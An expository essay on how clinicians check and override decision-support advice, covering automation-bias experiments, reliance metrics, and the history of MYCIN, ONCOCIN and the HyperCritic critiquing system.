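# Checking and Overriding Machine Advice: Rule-Based Systems and Opaque Learned Models in Medicine

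## What it takes to check and override a machine's advice

Decision support is software that gives advice or warnings to a person who makes the decision. In medicine that person is usually a doctor, nurse or pharmacist, and the advice may concern a diagnosis, a dose, a missing test or the chance that a patient will get worse. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) traces such programs to the 1970s, when they were time-consuming, connected poorly with other systems and seldom left the universities. By 2013 an estimated 41% of American hospitals with electronic records had decision support. The person who makes the decision remains responsible for what happens to the patient, and that responsibility means little unless they can sometimes tell that the advice is wrong.

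A junior doctor admitting a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, might add ibuprofen for a sore knee and see an alert that the combination can cause bleeding. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) built a simulated prescribing system with alerts of this kind for *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. Users could resolve an alert by removing the drug or by giving a reason for keeping it. The alert also linked to the drug's entry in the Australian Medicines Handbook, a standard reference.

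A warning like that typically comes from a rule-based system, a program that applies if-then rules written by people. The program shows the bleeding warning if the patient's medication list contains warfarin and the new order is an anti-inflammatory painkiller. To build a learned model, developers instead collect records of past patients, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs fit those records well. The finished model might take in forty measurements and return a single figure, such as a 70% risk of a dangerous infection. People chose the data and the training procedure, but nobody wrote the rules for getting from the measurements to that figure.

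Advice is traceable when someone can list and inspect the steps from inputs to conclusion. It is opaque when the user cannot follow those steps. This distinction only roughly matches the one between rule-based systems and learned models, although Sutton and colleagues count the difficulty of understanding a program's logic among the problems of learned systems.

### Checking, challenging and overriding

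Checking means finding out whether the advice is right. Challenging means asking for the reasons behind it or disputing them. Overriding means deciding against the advice or dismissing the warning. A doctor can do any one of these without the others. Overriding is by far the easiest. In the prescribing example, it takes a click and a few typed words, which don't show whether anyone checked the advice.

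Contesting a machine's advice requires more from the surrounding system than overriding it does. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024) lists among its requirements that the person contesting an output have grounds, that the other party be able to correct any errors the challenge reveals, and that the two be able to interact. An override button provides none of these. A doctor who dismisses a mistaken warning has dealt with one patient, but the rule behind it will fire again for the next. Designers sometimes treat overriding as a form of contesting anyway. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021), which covers the views of designers and developers, mentions letting users override recommendations as one way to make a system contestable.

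*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an analysis of public submissions on the subject, found that some people wanted to be able to dispute a system's design, training data and decision rules as well as its output. Several pointed out that complexity and opacity would make this hard. They were writing about people affected by decisions, who usually have less access to the system than a clinician does, but a clinician who cannot see the grounds for a machine's advice has the same trouble disputing them.

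### Three ways to check

One way to check a machine's advice is to verify its inputs, such as whether a patient still takes the warfarin on their medication list. Sutton and colleagues describe a program meant to ensure vaccination for patients without a spleen, who are prone to certain infections. The alert depended on an entry in the patient's problem list. Of the patients whose records contained the word "splenectomy", 71% had no such entry, so the program missed most of the people it was meant for, even though its medical rule was sound.

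The doctor can also check the advice by following the reasoning behind it. If she can see that the bleeding rule fires for every form of ibuprofen, she can judge that it applies much less to a gel rubbed on the knee. This works only when she can see the steps and knows enough medicine to spot the bad one.

The remaining way is to compare the conclusion with independent evidence, such as a drug reference, a repeated blood test or an examination of the patient. This requires no knowledge of how the program arrived at its advice, but someone has to look up or gather the evidence. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, examined how often people do this. They asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for invented patients. Each case included one drug that was plainly dangerous for that patient.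 In some cases there were no alerts. In others, the program gave no warning about the dangerous drug and wrongly flagged a safe one.

Without alerts, 47.1% of students opened the handbook entry for the dangerous drug, compared with 15.4% when the alerts were wrong. In the wrong-alert cases, 82.8% of students who did not open the entry missed the error and prescribed the drug, as did 45.9% of those who opened it. Some of that gap may reflect differences between students who look things up and those who do not, rather than the effect of reading the entry.

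Opacity completely prevents only one of these checks, following the machine's reasoning. It also makes the inputs harder to verify, because a doctor who does not know which of forty measurements drove the figure does not know which to re-measure. The doctor can still compare the advice with independent evidence, if there is any. A doctor can look up a drug interaction in a handbook, but has only other imperfect signs for checking a forecast that a patient will deteriorate tonight. I expect opacity to be the biggest problem in cases like that.

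Fok and Weld go further in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), arguing that following the reasoning matters little for the decision at hand, and that an explanation helps a person decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. If a program says only that a maze has a way through, for example, the user must solve the maze to confirm it. If the program also draws the path, the user can check it by tracing it. A list of the factors that weighed most in a prediction doesn't allow this kind of check, even when the list is accurate. Of the 29 experimental tasks in their table, five had explanations that allowed verification, and in those five the person and the machine together outperformed either alone. In three more the pair also outperformed either alone, but it did so without the explanations too. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, from studies with published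 results, so the table illustrates their theory more than it tests it. They also allow that an accurate account of the reasoning may help people who debug a system or want to know whether it will work elsewhere.

### Where opacity comes from

People usually attribute a model's opacity to its complexity. A model may combine thousands of fitted numbers, and reading them all would not help someone understand it. A large collection of rules can also be opaque, because the rules' joint effect may be hard to foresee even when each rule is plain.

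Secrecy is another source of opacity. For commercial reasons, a company may keep a page of simple rules secret as easily as a large model. The display is a further source, because a hospital may own a legible rule but show its doctors only the words "high risk". For a clinician with two minutes per patient, that rule is as opaque as a model that no one understands. *How the machine thinks*, an essay on opacity in machine learning, also separates secrecy from the opacity that arises from the algorithms and their scale, but its third source is technical illiteracy rather than the display.

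Rules can be hidden from users, and some learned models are readable, meaning they are simple enough for a person to inspect the effect of each input. For more complex models, developers often supply an after-the-fact explanation, which is produced by a separate method and may not match what the model computed. Even when someone could trace the advice, the user may not see the trace, and seeing it may not help the user catch errors.

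### Why an override rate is not enough

Hospitals can easily count overrides. Suppose a program gives 100 pieces of advice, 10 of them wrong, and two clinicians each override 15.

| | Clinician A | Clinician B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong advice overridden | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong advice followed | 5 | 10 |
| Right advice overridden | 10 | 15 |
| Right advice followed | 80 | 75 |
| Override rate | 15% | 15% |
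| Share of errors caught | 50% | 0% |

Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, uses the same definitions. A over-relies 5 times and under-relies 10 times, while B over-relies 10 times and under-relies 15 times. Their override rates are identical because the rate combines good and bad rejections and leaves out wrong advice that was followed. Someone who overrode 15 pieces of advice at random would catch 1.5 errors on average, so B, who caught none, does worse than chance.

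If each case offers only two options, so that rejecting right advice always means a wrong decision, A makes 85 right decisions, fewer than the 90 that would have come from following the program every time. Whether A's pattern is still better depends on how much harm the errors do, since a missed fatal interaction is worse than many needless changes of painkiller.

Reviewers can improve on the raw count by judging which overrides were appropriate, meaning clinically justified by stated criteria. They would judge 5 of A's 15 overrides appropriate and none of B's. But a review of overrides alone misses the wrong advice that clinicians followed.

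Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate how often a person follows advice from how well the person tells good advice from bad. They define the reliance level, γ, over the cases where the person's own first judgement differed from the machine's:

γ = Pr(final decision = machine's advice | machine's advice ≠ person's first judgement)

Suppose A and B both initially disagreed with the program in the same 25 cases, 10 where it was wrong and 15 where it was right. Each kept their own decision in 15 cases and switched to the program's in 10, so γ is 40% for both. A clinician who could tell perfectly when the program was right would switch in only those 15 cases, for a γ of 60% and 100 right decisions. By this definition, A and B under-rely on the program by the same amount, even though B followed all of its wrong advice.

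The difference between them shows up in the losses. A perfect judge who had to override 15 times would reject 5 right pieces of advice and score 95. Those 5 lost decisions are what Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and both clinicians bear it. The rest of the shortfall, 10 decisions for A and 20 for B, is discrimination loss, the price of not telling the cases apart. (The paper scales both losses by the most that person and machine could gain from working together, and its ideal judge has to work from probabilities, since real cases seldom reveal which advice is wrong.)

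That last point matters when assigning blame. If a program is right nine times in ten and nothing in the case looks odd, a clinician may reasonably follow its advice and still be wrong. Fok and Weld therefore distinguish outcome-graded reliance, judged by whether the advice turned out to be right, from strategy-graded reliance, judged by whether following it was a reasonable policy. The counts in the table are outcome-graded.

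It also helps to know what the person thought before seeing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when someone starts with the right answer and gives it up for wrong advice, which leaves out people who would have erred anyway. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, experts made 560 assessments with a program's help and switched to its side of a diagnostic threshold in 67. They were right to switch in 29 and wrong in 38. Nobody could have identified these switches from the final decisions alone. In a design called critiquing, the user first proposes a plan and the program then comments on it.

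### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over evidence that contradicts it. It leads to commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which people missed events that an automated aid failed to announce and also followed its incorrect directives. Eighty undergraduates worked at a simulated cockpit display with gauges and a map. Some also had the aid, which announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told this group that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always accurate. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six. People with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while people without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six directives that the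 instruments contradicted, and its users obeyed an average of 3.92 of them. These users estimated the aid's reliability at about 81%, when it was actually 94%, so overestimating the aid cannot explain their errors.

Yet the group with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a review centred on healthcare, likewise reports that decision support mostly improves performance and that people tend to overlook the new errors that come with it.

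Lyell and colleagues measured those errors in the prescribing experiment. Students missed the dangerous drug in 49.1% of cases without alerts, 8.3% with correct alerts and 77.8% with wrong ones. When a false alert flagged a safe drug, they left it out in 64.3% of cases, compared with 7.4% without alerts. The researchers had warned them that alerts were occasionally incorrect and told them to double-check. These were students in a simulation, and half the cases with alerts had wrong ones, so the percentages do not apply to a working hospital, though the direction of the effect is hard to doubt.

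Opacity had little to do with either result, since the contradicting gauge was on the display and the handbook was one click away. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* says that complacency can arise with any type of decision support, though it may be worse with learned models, which can go on making confident predictions about patients unlike those in their training data. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) say that people are more likely to trust automation too much when it is harder to verify that it is working. They also conclude that explanations are often not enough to reduce automation bias. If they are right, a readable rule helps mainly when it makes checking quicker.

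Omission errors are harder to catch. When the program gives no warning, the screen shows no steps to follow and no advice to override, and the hospital's override log has no entry for the case. Someone will notice the error only if they are looking at the patient or the handbook for another reason.

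## MYCIN: a rule-based program that could be asked why

MYCIN was a rule-based system that advised physicians on antibiotics. A group at Stanford University built it in the 1970s, first for bacteria in the blood and then for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. These infections can kill before the laboratory has identified the organism, so physicians often choose a drug based on partial evidence, such as a recent operation or the shape of the bacteria under a microscope. MYCIN asked for that evidence one question at a time, then listed the likely organisms and recommended a treatment. At any question, the physician could type WHY instead of answering.

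This feature began as a debugging tool. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by members of the project, recounts that Edward Shortliffe, one of MYCIN's designers, added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The group then realised that a physician could use the same display if it were in English. They took a more demanding aim from a 1973 essay by Gorry, a researcher at M.I.T., who wanted a program to identify the steps and facts behind a conclusion so that an expert could correct them. Over the next two years Randall Davis, who had joined the project, turned the old command into WHY and added a second one, HOW.

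### How MYCIN reached its advice

One of MYCIN's simpler rules, Rule 009, concludes that an organism is Neisseria if it is gram-negative and round. (The Gram stain is a dye test that divides most bacteria into gram-positive and gram-negative.) The rule has a certainty factor of 0.8, on a scale from -1 to 1, which the program printed as "strongly suggestive evidence". MYCIN had about 200 such rules in 1975 and later about 500. Their writers built them from 60 building blocks, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule into English. The physician therefore read the same rule that the program had run, whereas an explanation constructed afterward may not match what a program did.

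MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it tried the rules that could conclude something about identity. If a rule's IF part needed a fact the program did not have, such as the family the organism belonged to, finding that fact became a new goal with its own rules. If no rule could supply a fact, such as the Gram stain, MYCIN asked the physician for it. It stored every goal, question and rule in a record called the history tree, along with which rules had failed and why.

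The program then sorted the candidate organisms by certainty and cut the list at the largest gap. It looked for drugs that would cover every remaining organism, allowing for conditions such as allergies, pregnancy and liver disease. At first this last stage was ordinary LISP code rather than rules, and the explanation commands could not explain it, so William Clancey, then a doctoral student on the project, worked on moving it into rules.

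### The dialogue around Rule 037

*Methods for Generating Explanations* by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, revised from a 1977 paper, includes part of a consultation in which the physician uses both commands. After fourteen questions, MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the physician typed WHY. The program first restated the physician's question as it had interpreted it, because a bare "why" can mean several things. It then explained that it had asked about the infection in order to determine the organism's category.

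Below that, it listed what it had already established about the organism, which was gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). If the patient had also caught the infection outside hospital, Rule 037 would conclude, with a factor of 0.8, that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. The rule also gave a factor of 0.1 to *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

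When the physician typed WHY a second time, MYCIN moved up one level and explained that Rule 003 used the category to identify the organism. HOW worked in the opposite direction, tracing a conclusion back to its source. When the physician typed HOW and the number of the line about oxygen, MYCIN printed that Rule 027 had given 0.8 to "facultative" and 0.2 to "anaerobic" (growing only without oxygen). The line about the Gram stain came from the physician's answer to question 11, not from a rule, so MYCIN printed "You said so" and the question number.

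Suppose the laboratory slip read gram-positive but the physician typed the wrong answer. If she was surprised to see Enterobacteriaceae in the results, she could use HOW to trace the conclusion to Rule 037, then to the line about the stain, and then to question 11. She would need to check only that answer against the slip, not the other fourteen. Once she corrected it, Rule 037 would fail at its first clause. But if the slip itself was wrong because a technician had botched the staining, the trace would only show her which test to repeat.

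Physicians could also ask about conclusions that MYCIN had not reached. When one asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, the program cited Rule 033, the only rule that could have identified the organism as streptococcus, and the clause that had failed. That clause required a round organism, and this one was a rod. Physicians could therefore investigate omissions, but only if they already had the missing organism in mind.

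### The certainty arithmetic

*Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another account from inside the project, sets out how the program calculated certainties. It took the lowest certainty among a rule's clauses and multiplied it by the rule's own factor:

certainty of conclusion = rule's factor × lowest certainty among the clauses

In the printed dialogue, Rule 037 was still waiting for its fourth fact. If the physician answered with a firm no, and had been equally firm about the stain, the values would be:

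| Clause of Rule 037 | Where the fact came from | Certainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gram-negative | The physician, question 11 | 1.0 |
| Rod-shaped | Already established as definite | 1.0 |
| Facultative | Rule 027 | 0.8 |
| Not caught in hospital | The physician, question 15 | 1.0 |

The lowest certainty is 0.8, so the rule gives the Enterobacteriaceae 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and *Pseudomonas* 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. A clause generally needed a certainty above 0.2 to count as satisfied, so the 0.2 for "anaerobic" would not have triggered a rule that required an anaerobic organism.

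When two rules bore on the same conclusion, MYCIN combined their results, X and Y, as follows:

- both positive: X + Y(1 − X)
- opposite signs: (X + Y) / (1 − the smaller of |X| and |Y|)

Two negative results combined like two positive ones, with the sign reversed. A second rule supporting the Enterobacteriaceae at 0.5 would raise the certainty factor from 0.64 to 0.82, while a rule opposing them at -0.5 would instead lower it to 0.28.

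The formula for opposite signs replaced one that totalled the evidence for and against separately and subtracted the second total from the first. Under the original formula, eight or nine supporting rules could bring the total in favour to 0.999, and a single opposing rule at 0.8 would then cut the result to 0.199, just below the threshold. This occasionally led MYCIN to wrong conclusions, so the group changed the formula in about 1977. The new formula gives 0.995 for the same evidence. The error could occur even when every rule was medically sound, so a physician would not have found it by reading the rules one at a time.

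The 0.64 also would not reveal a mistyped stain, because MYCIN treated a firm answer as certain. Users could attach a certainty to an answer, but this helped only if they already had doubts. A physician who had entered the stain at 0.5 would have seen the result fall to 0.40.

A factor is also not a probability. Some factors came from published statistics, but most combined an organism's likelihood with the harm it would do if untreated. The rule that suggests treating burned patients for *Pseudomonas* leaves out several other organisms that can infect burns, because *Pseudomonas* is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. WHY would print that rule and its factor, but not the judgement about danger that went into the factor.

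The exact values of the certainty factors often made no difference to the treatment MYCIN recommended. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every rule's factor to a coarser scale. With only the values 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, MYCIN changed its list of organisms in five cases but its treatment in only one. With only 0, 0.5 and 1, it changed the treatment in three. Treatment changed less often than the list of organisms partly because one drug often covers many organisms. A physician who disagreed with MYCIN would usually have done better to dispute a rule's content than whether its factor should be 0.7 or 0.8.

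In February 1976 the group argued by e-mail about the meningitis rules, which Victor Yu was writing with certainty factors as low as 0.05. Two rules with factors of 0.1 combine to 0.19, which is below the threshold for affecting the rules that depend on them, but three combine to 0.27, which is above it. Clancey objected that a physician who looked at the whole patient might find that the small observations made no sense together, and might ask why someone had prescribed the patient steroids. Yu had told the group that merging his small rules into larger ones would produce far more rules, and that he could not be sure of covering every combination.

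Shortliffe later moved towards belief networks, which link facts and conclusions through ordinary probabilities. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe describe the theoretical and practical limits of certainty factors and argue that belief networks overcome many of them.

### What a rule leaves out

Clancey also came to think that the rules themselves were poor explanations. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, he argued that a rule linking findings to a conclusion condenses a piece of medical theory, and that only the theory can justify the rule. One of his examples is a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. The drug binds to calcium in growing teeth and bones and can stain the teeth permanently. A rule that mentions only the child's age and the drug omits this reason, so a trace cannot print it.

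The missing reason matters most when a physician is considering an override. If a child has a life-threatening infection and nothing else is likely to work, stained teeth are an acceptable side effect. A physician who knows that the rule exists to prevent staining can see that at once. Without the reason, the physician can confirm that MYCIN applied the rule correctly but can't judge whether this case justifies an exception.

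Clancey's other complaint was about strategy, the order in which the program pursues its goals and tries its rules. The order of clauses within a rule can also reflect strategy. For example, a rule writer might put a test of the patient's age before a question about alcoholism so that the program never asks whether a young child is an alcoholic. The printed rule lists both conditions but doesn't explain that the age test is there to prevent a pointless question.

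The group tried several ways to supply what was missing. Some MYCIN rules carried a note with the writer's name, a sentence of justification and a journal reference. For a successor program, NEOMYCIN, Clancey wrote the strategy as separate rules that did not mention particular diseases. This made it possible to explain the strategy, but translating rules into English no longer produced a useful explanation. John Kunz's AI/MM reasoned from physiological principles about disorders of the body's fluids and salts, and could print a causal explanation.

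Jerry Wallis, working with Shortliffe from 1980, built a prototype around chains of cause and effect. He rated each concept for complexity and importance, and each rule for complexity. The program used these ratings to fit its explanation to the user's expertise and the amount of detail the user wanted. MYCIN had given the same rule to a specialist, who may need only the link that is unusual in a particular patient, and to a student, who may need every step.

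Even with a complete set of reasons to give, MYCIN would have had difficulty working out what the user was asking. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* describes seminars in 1979 and 1980 in which the group went through MYCIN's poor answers. Some simple questions could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew and what the conversation had already covered. MYCIN did not keep track of the conversation, so the user had to spell out every question in full.

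### What physicians asked for

The group had assumed from the start that physicians would want explanations. Teach and Shortliffe tested this assumption with a survey in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes* in 1980. Of the 146 respondents, 85 were physicians who had registered for a tutorial on medical computing at Stanford, and 61 came from a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated physicians. They rated fifteen statements about what an advisory program should be able to do, from -2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

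A program's ability to explain its decisions ranked first, with an average score of 1.42, followed by being portable and available anywhere, at 1.14. Never making an error in treatment planning scored -0.25, and never making an incorrect diagnosis scored -0.45. On average, these physicians were willing to accept a program that made mistakes, but they wanted it to explain its reasoning. Becoming the standard for acceptable practice scored lowest, at -0.80.

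The averages may not hold for the whole profession, because most of these physicians were close to academic medicine and 41% of the random sample replied. The tutorial cannot explain the result, since registrants filled in the questionnaire before it. Half of them filled it in again afterwards, and their demands had risen overall, but the ranking stayed the same.

The survey measured what physicians wanted and contains no evidence that explanations helped them catch errors. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a dogmatic program even if it was accurate, but they were predicting behaviour from ratings of statements. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter from the project, is more cautious. It concedes that the group had relied on intuition about the value of explanations and could not prove it without a controlled study in a clinic. None of MYCIN's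 three formal evaluations tested whether WHY and HOW helped anyone find a mistake planted in the advice.

### A blinded test of the advice

Those evaluations measured the quality of the advice. In the first two, experts approved of about 75% of MYCIN's recommendations for blood infections, but they knew they were judging a computer. One objected that the program could not adequately assess how sick the patient was. *The Problem of Evaluation* explains that the group could not tell whether 75% was a poor score or about as good as anyone would get, because nobody had given human specialists the same test.

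Yu, Fagan and colleagues removed both problems in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital. For each case, the researchers collected ten treatments, including MYCIN's and the one the patient had received. The other eight came from five Stanford specialists in infectious diseases, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. Eight outside specialists then rated all the treatments without knowing who had proposed them or that one came from a program.

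| Source of treatment | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases accepted by a majority | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists (average) | 55.5% | 4.4 of 10 | 0.4 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Fellow | 60% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
| Student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

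MYCIN received the most acceptable ratings, 52 out of 80, and the best of the Stanford specialists received 50. With only ten cases, it is fair to conclude that MYCIN's advice was about as good as the specialists'. The physicians who had treated the patients also covered every treatable organism, but often by prescribing several broad-spectrum drugs where one or none would have been enough.

Any two of the outside specialists gave the same verdict on a treatment only 59% of the time. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN and four of the specialists recommended penicillin. The other four would have added a second drug and rated penicillin alone unacceptable. If a physician had overridden MYCIN in that case, the verdict on the override would have depended on which four specialists reviewed it.

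This study tested the program's decisions but not its explanations. The outside specialists saw a summary of each case and a list of treatments, but no rules.

### Why it stayed in the laboratory

Physicians never used MYCIN in routine care. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* attributes this mainly to mundane obstacles. A physician who wanted advice would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a long series of typed questions, many about laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. MYCIN ran on a shared research computer, and a consultation could take half an hour or even an hour when the machine was busy. Most physicians were also satisfied with their own way of choosing antibiotics, although studies of prescribing suggested that they needed help.

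Physicians could question MYCIN's reasoning at every step, but they could not volunteer a finding they thought crucial. They had to wait for the program to ask about it. The designers chose this arrangement because they expected the program to interpret free text badly enough to annoy users.

There were other reasons. Two of the project's experts in infectious diseases were leaving Stanford, money for extending the rules was hard to find, and the computer scientists had become more interested in MYCIN's flaws than in deploying it. The group stopped active work on MYCIN in late 1978 and moved on to ONCOCIN, a program that gave advice on cancer treatment and was designed to fit a clinic's routine.

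Over the next five years the rules went out of date, as new antibiotics, the third-generation cephalosporins, changed the treatment of many common infections. A physician who consulted MYCIN in 1983 could have traced every step of its advice and found each rule medically plausible. The history tree recorded the rules that MYCIN had tried, so it would not have shown that rules for the new drugs were missing.

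## ONCOCIN and XCON: expert systems in daily use

In May 1981, physicians in Stanford's oncology clinic began using ONCOCIN, the next program from MYCIN's designers. Like MYCIN, it was rule-based, but it advised on cancer chemotherapy, where much of the knowledge it needed was already written down. The clinic ran protocols, which are formal experiments comparing alternative treatments for one kind of tumour. *An Expert System for Oncology Protocol Management*, by Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues, reports that the document for a single protocol often ran to 40 to 60 pages and could call for eight to ten drugs. A major cancer centre might have 30 to 60 protocols in use. Physicians in a busy clinic tended to work from memory, so some patients suffered avoidable side effects and others received too little treatment.

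Physicians could also check ONCOCIN's advice against the protocols. If a dose looked wrong, they could look it up, much as the students in the prescribing experiment could open the drug handbook. But no protocol covered every problem that could arise during treatment, so physicians had to use their own judgement for the rest.

### Filling in the plan

After examining a patient, the physician used a video terminal to review earlier visits and enter the day's findings. ONCOCIN's Interviewer controlled the display, and its Reasoner applied the rules and filled in a plan with the drugs, doses and tests. The physician could read an explanation of each recommendation, then approve the plan or enter a different one and give a reason. The program stored these changes for later review, so an override could lead someone to correct a rule.

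Like MYCIN, ONCOCIN could translate its rules into English. Rule 75, for example, covers two drug combinations for Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. At the start of the first treatment cycle after an aborted one, the rule sets the dose at 75% of the previous dose if the blood counts do not call for a reduction.

Rule 78 applies when the blood counts call for a reduction and no other rule has settled the dose. It lowers the previous dose by the minimum of two "attenuations", one for low white cells and one for low platelets. If the white cells alone would justify giving 75% of the previous dose and the platelets alone 50%, the minimum attenuation could mean either the smaller cut, which leaves 75%, or the smaller remaining dose, which is 50%. A cancer specialist would presumably assume the second, since the worse blood count ought to set the limit. But the English wording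 allows both readings, so even a physician who read the rule carefully had to use her own medical knowledge to interpret it.

ONCOCIN's designers fixed one of the faults that Clancey had found in MYCIN, whose strategy was hidden in the order of its rules. They put the strategy in separate lists of steps called control blocks. The program could print these in English, so a physician could see the order of the steps as well as the rules. The block for calculating a dose, for example, starts by finding the current reduction and the maximum allowable dose, and ends by scaling the dose to the patient's body surface area.

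### When the program and the physicians disagreed

David Hickam, Shortliffe and others at Stanford tested ONCOCIN's advice on 415 earlier visits by 39 patients. They compared its plan for each visit with the treatment the physician had chosen. The two agreed in 189 visits, or 46%. For the other visits, experts rated both treatments without knowing which came from the program. The physicians' treatments averaged 3.10 out of 4 and the program's averaged 3.06.

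A disagreement therefore did not show whether the physician or the program was wrong, and blaming all 226 on either side would have been badly misleading.

Equal averages can also arise in different ways. The experts might have found the two plans about equally good at nearly every visit, so that it hardly mattered which one the patient got. Or they might have given the program 4 and the physician 2 at half of the visits, and the reverse at the other half. Both would then average 3, but a physician who always picked the better plan would average 4, so a great deal would depend on whether physicians could tell good advice from bad. The two averages do not show how close ONCOCIN's clinic was to this second case.

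The program and the physicians made dosing errors in opposite directions. Too high a dose of chemotherapy can damage the bone marrow within weeks, while the harm from too low a dose may appear only when the tumour grows back. Because the errors were in opposite directions, comparing the program's dose with the physician's could expose either kind, provided that someone worked out why the doses differed.

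### Putting the physician's plan first

ONCOCIN's users found it annoying to override the program often. Each time they preferred a different treatment, they had to replace the plan the program had filled in and justify the change, even if their choice was reasonable. If their choices differed from ONCOCIN's as often as in the 415 visits studied, this could have happened at more than half of their visits. The true share was probably lower, because the physicians in the study had chosen treatments without seeing ONCOCIN's plan, and some might have accepted it if they had.

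Curtis Langlotz and Shortliffe responded with a new version that reversed the order, so that the physician entered a plan first. This design was called critiquing. ONCOCIN worked out its own plan in the background and compared the two, moving down the treatment hierarchy from the overall treatment to the drugs and their doses. It interrupted the physician only to comment on significant differences.

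Suppose a patient with Hodgkin's disease is starting a new cycle after an aborted one. Her blood counts are normal, and her physician plans to give the full previous dose. The program's plan has the same drug combination, so the comparison moves to the doses, where Rule 75 sets 75% of the previous dose. The critique can then focus on that difference and the rule behind it. The physician may have forgotten about the aborted cycle. Or the patient may have stopped treatment because of a death in the family, after tolerating the drugs well. The rule's conditions include whether a cycle was aborted but not the reason, so in that case the physician would have a good reason to keep the full dose.

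The explanation is also easier to use when the program compares its plan with the physician's. A MYCIN user had to decide which of many conclusions to question, whereas the comparison shows the step where the two plans differ. Because the physician commits to a plan before seeing the program's, the hospital can later check whether the program changed her mind. Researchers have since run experiments with learned models to test the effect of deciding before seeing advice.

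Critiquing can miss data errors because the physician and the program rely on the same inputs. If a nurse enters a white cell count of 4,500 as 5,400, both will work from the wrong number. They may well arrive at the same dose, and the program will then have nothing to comment on. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that the dose is right than it seems.

### Comments from the medical record

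ONCOCIN had to produce a complete plan of its own before it could criticise anyone else's, but not every program needs to do this. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, pointed out that a program can check whether a physician's plan is reasonable far more easily than it can create one.

Perry Miller's program ATTENDING critiqued plans for anaesthesia. Another critiquing program, HT-Advisor, was available over the American Medical Association's electronic network. Physicians could dial in, type a description of a patient with high blood pressure and the drugs they meant to prescribe, and receive either approval or suggested changes. *Critiquing Based on Computer-Stored Medical Records* (van der Lei, 1991) describes HyperCritic, which avoided the typing by reading the electronic records that some Dutch general practitioners already kept.

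HyperCritic dealt only with the treatment of high blood pressure. It first worked out from the record what the doctor had done at a visit, such as starting a drug or changing a dose. It then checked each action for four kinds of problem: a condition that made the action unsafe, a missing preparation, missing monitoring, and a harmful result such as a side effect. For example, if a doctor continued a diuretic that can lower potassium, HyperCritic checked whether anyone had measured the patient's potassium.

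To test HyperCritic, van der Lei gave it and eight physicians the records of 20 patients, covering 243 visits. The physicians wrote comments on the treatment and later judged one another's comments. They also judged the comments that only HyperCritic had made, without knowing that a computer had written them. Van der Lei counted a comment as accepted if at least six of the eight physicians thought it correct, debatable if four or five did, and rejected if fewer did.

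| Panel's verdict | Comments HyperCritic made | Comments HyperCritic did not make |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted | 118 | 142 |
| Debatable | 41 | 74 |
| Rejected | 10 | 83 |
| Total | 169 | 299 |

The panel rejected only 6% of HyperCritic's comments. But HyperCritic missed 55% of the comments that the panel accepted, including 80 about diagnosis, which lay outside the area it was built for. A doctor would therefore have had good reason to read its comments, but very little reason to assume that a decision was sound because HyperCritic had not commented on it.

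Twenty of HyperCritic's accepted comments were also ones that none of the eight physicians had made. One of these comments concerned a doctor who had increased a patient's treatment in August and not seen him again until the following January. It stated that the effect of such a change should be measured within six weeks, and all eight physicians agreed once they saw it. A program that looks for missing steps can catch such omissions even when the doctor has no particular doubt to investigate.

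Van der Lei also scored each physician and the program against the majority opinion, using an index of merit:

index of merit = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Sensitivity is the share of the majority's accepted comments that the individual also accepted, and specificity is the equivalent share for rejected comments. HyperCritic had a sensitivity of 0.74 and a specificity of 0.88, for an index of 0.62. The physicians' indexes ranged from 0.30 to 0.56. The physician with the lowest index accepted almost every comment, and so had a sensitivity of 0.94 but a specificity of only 0.36.

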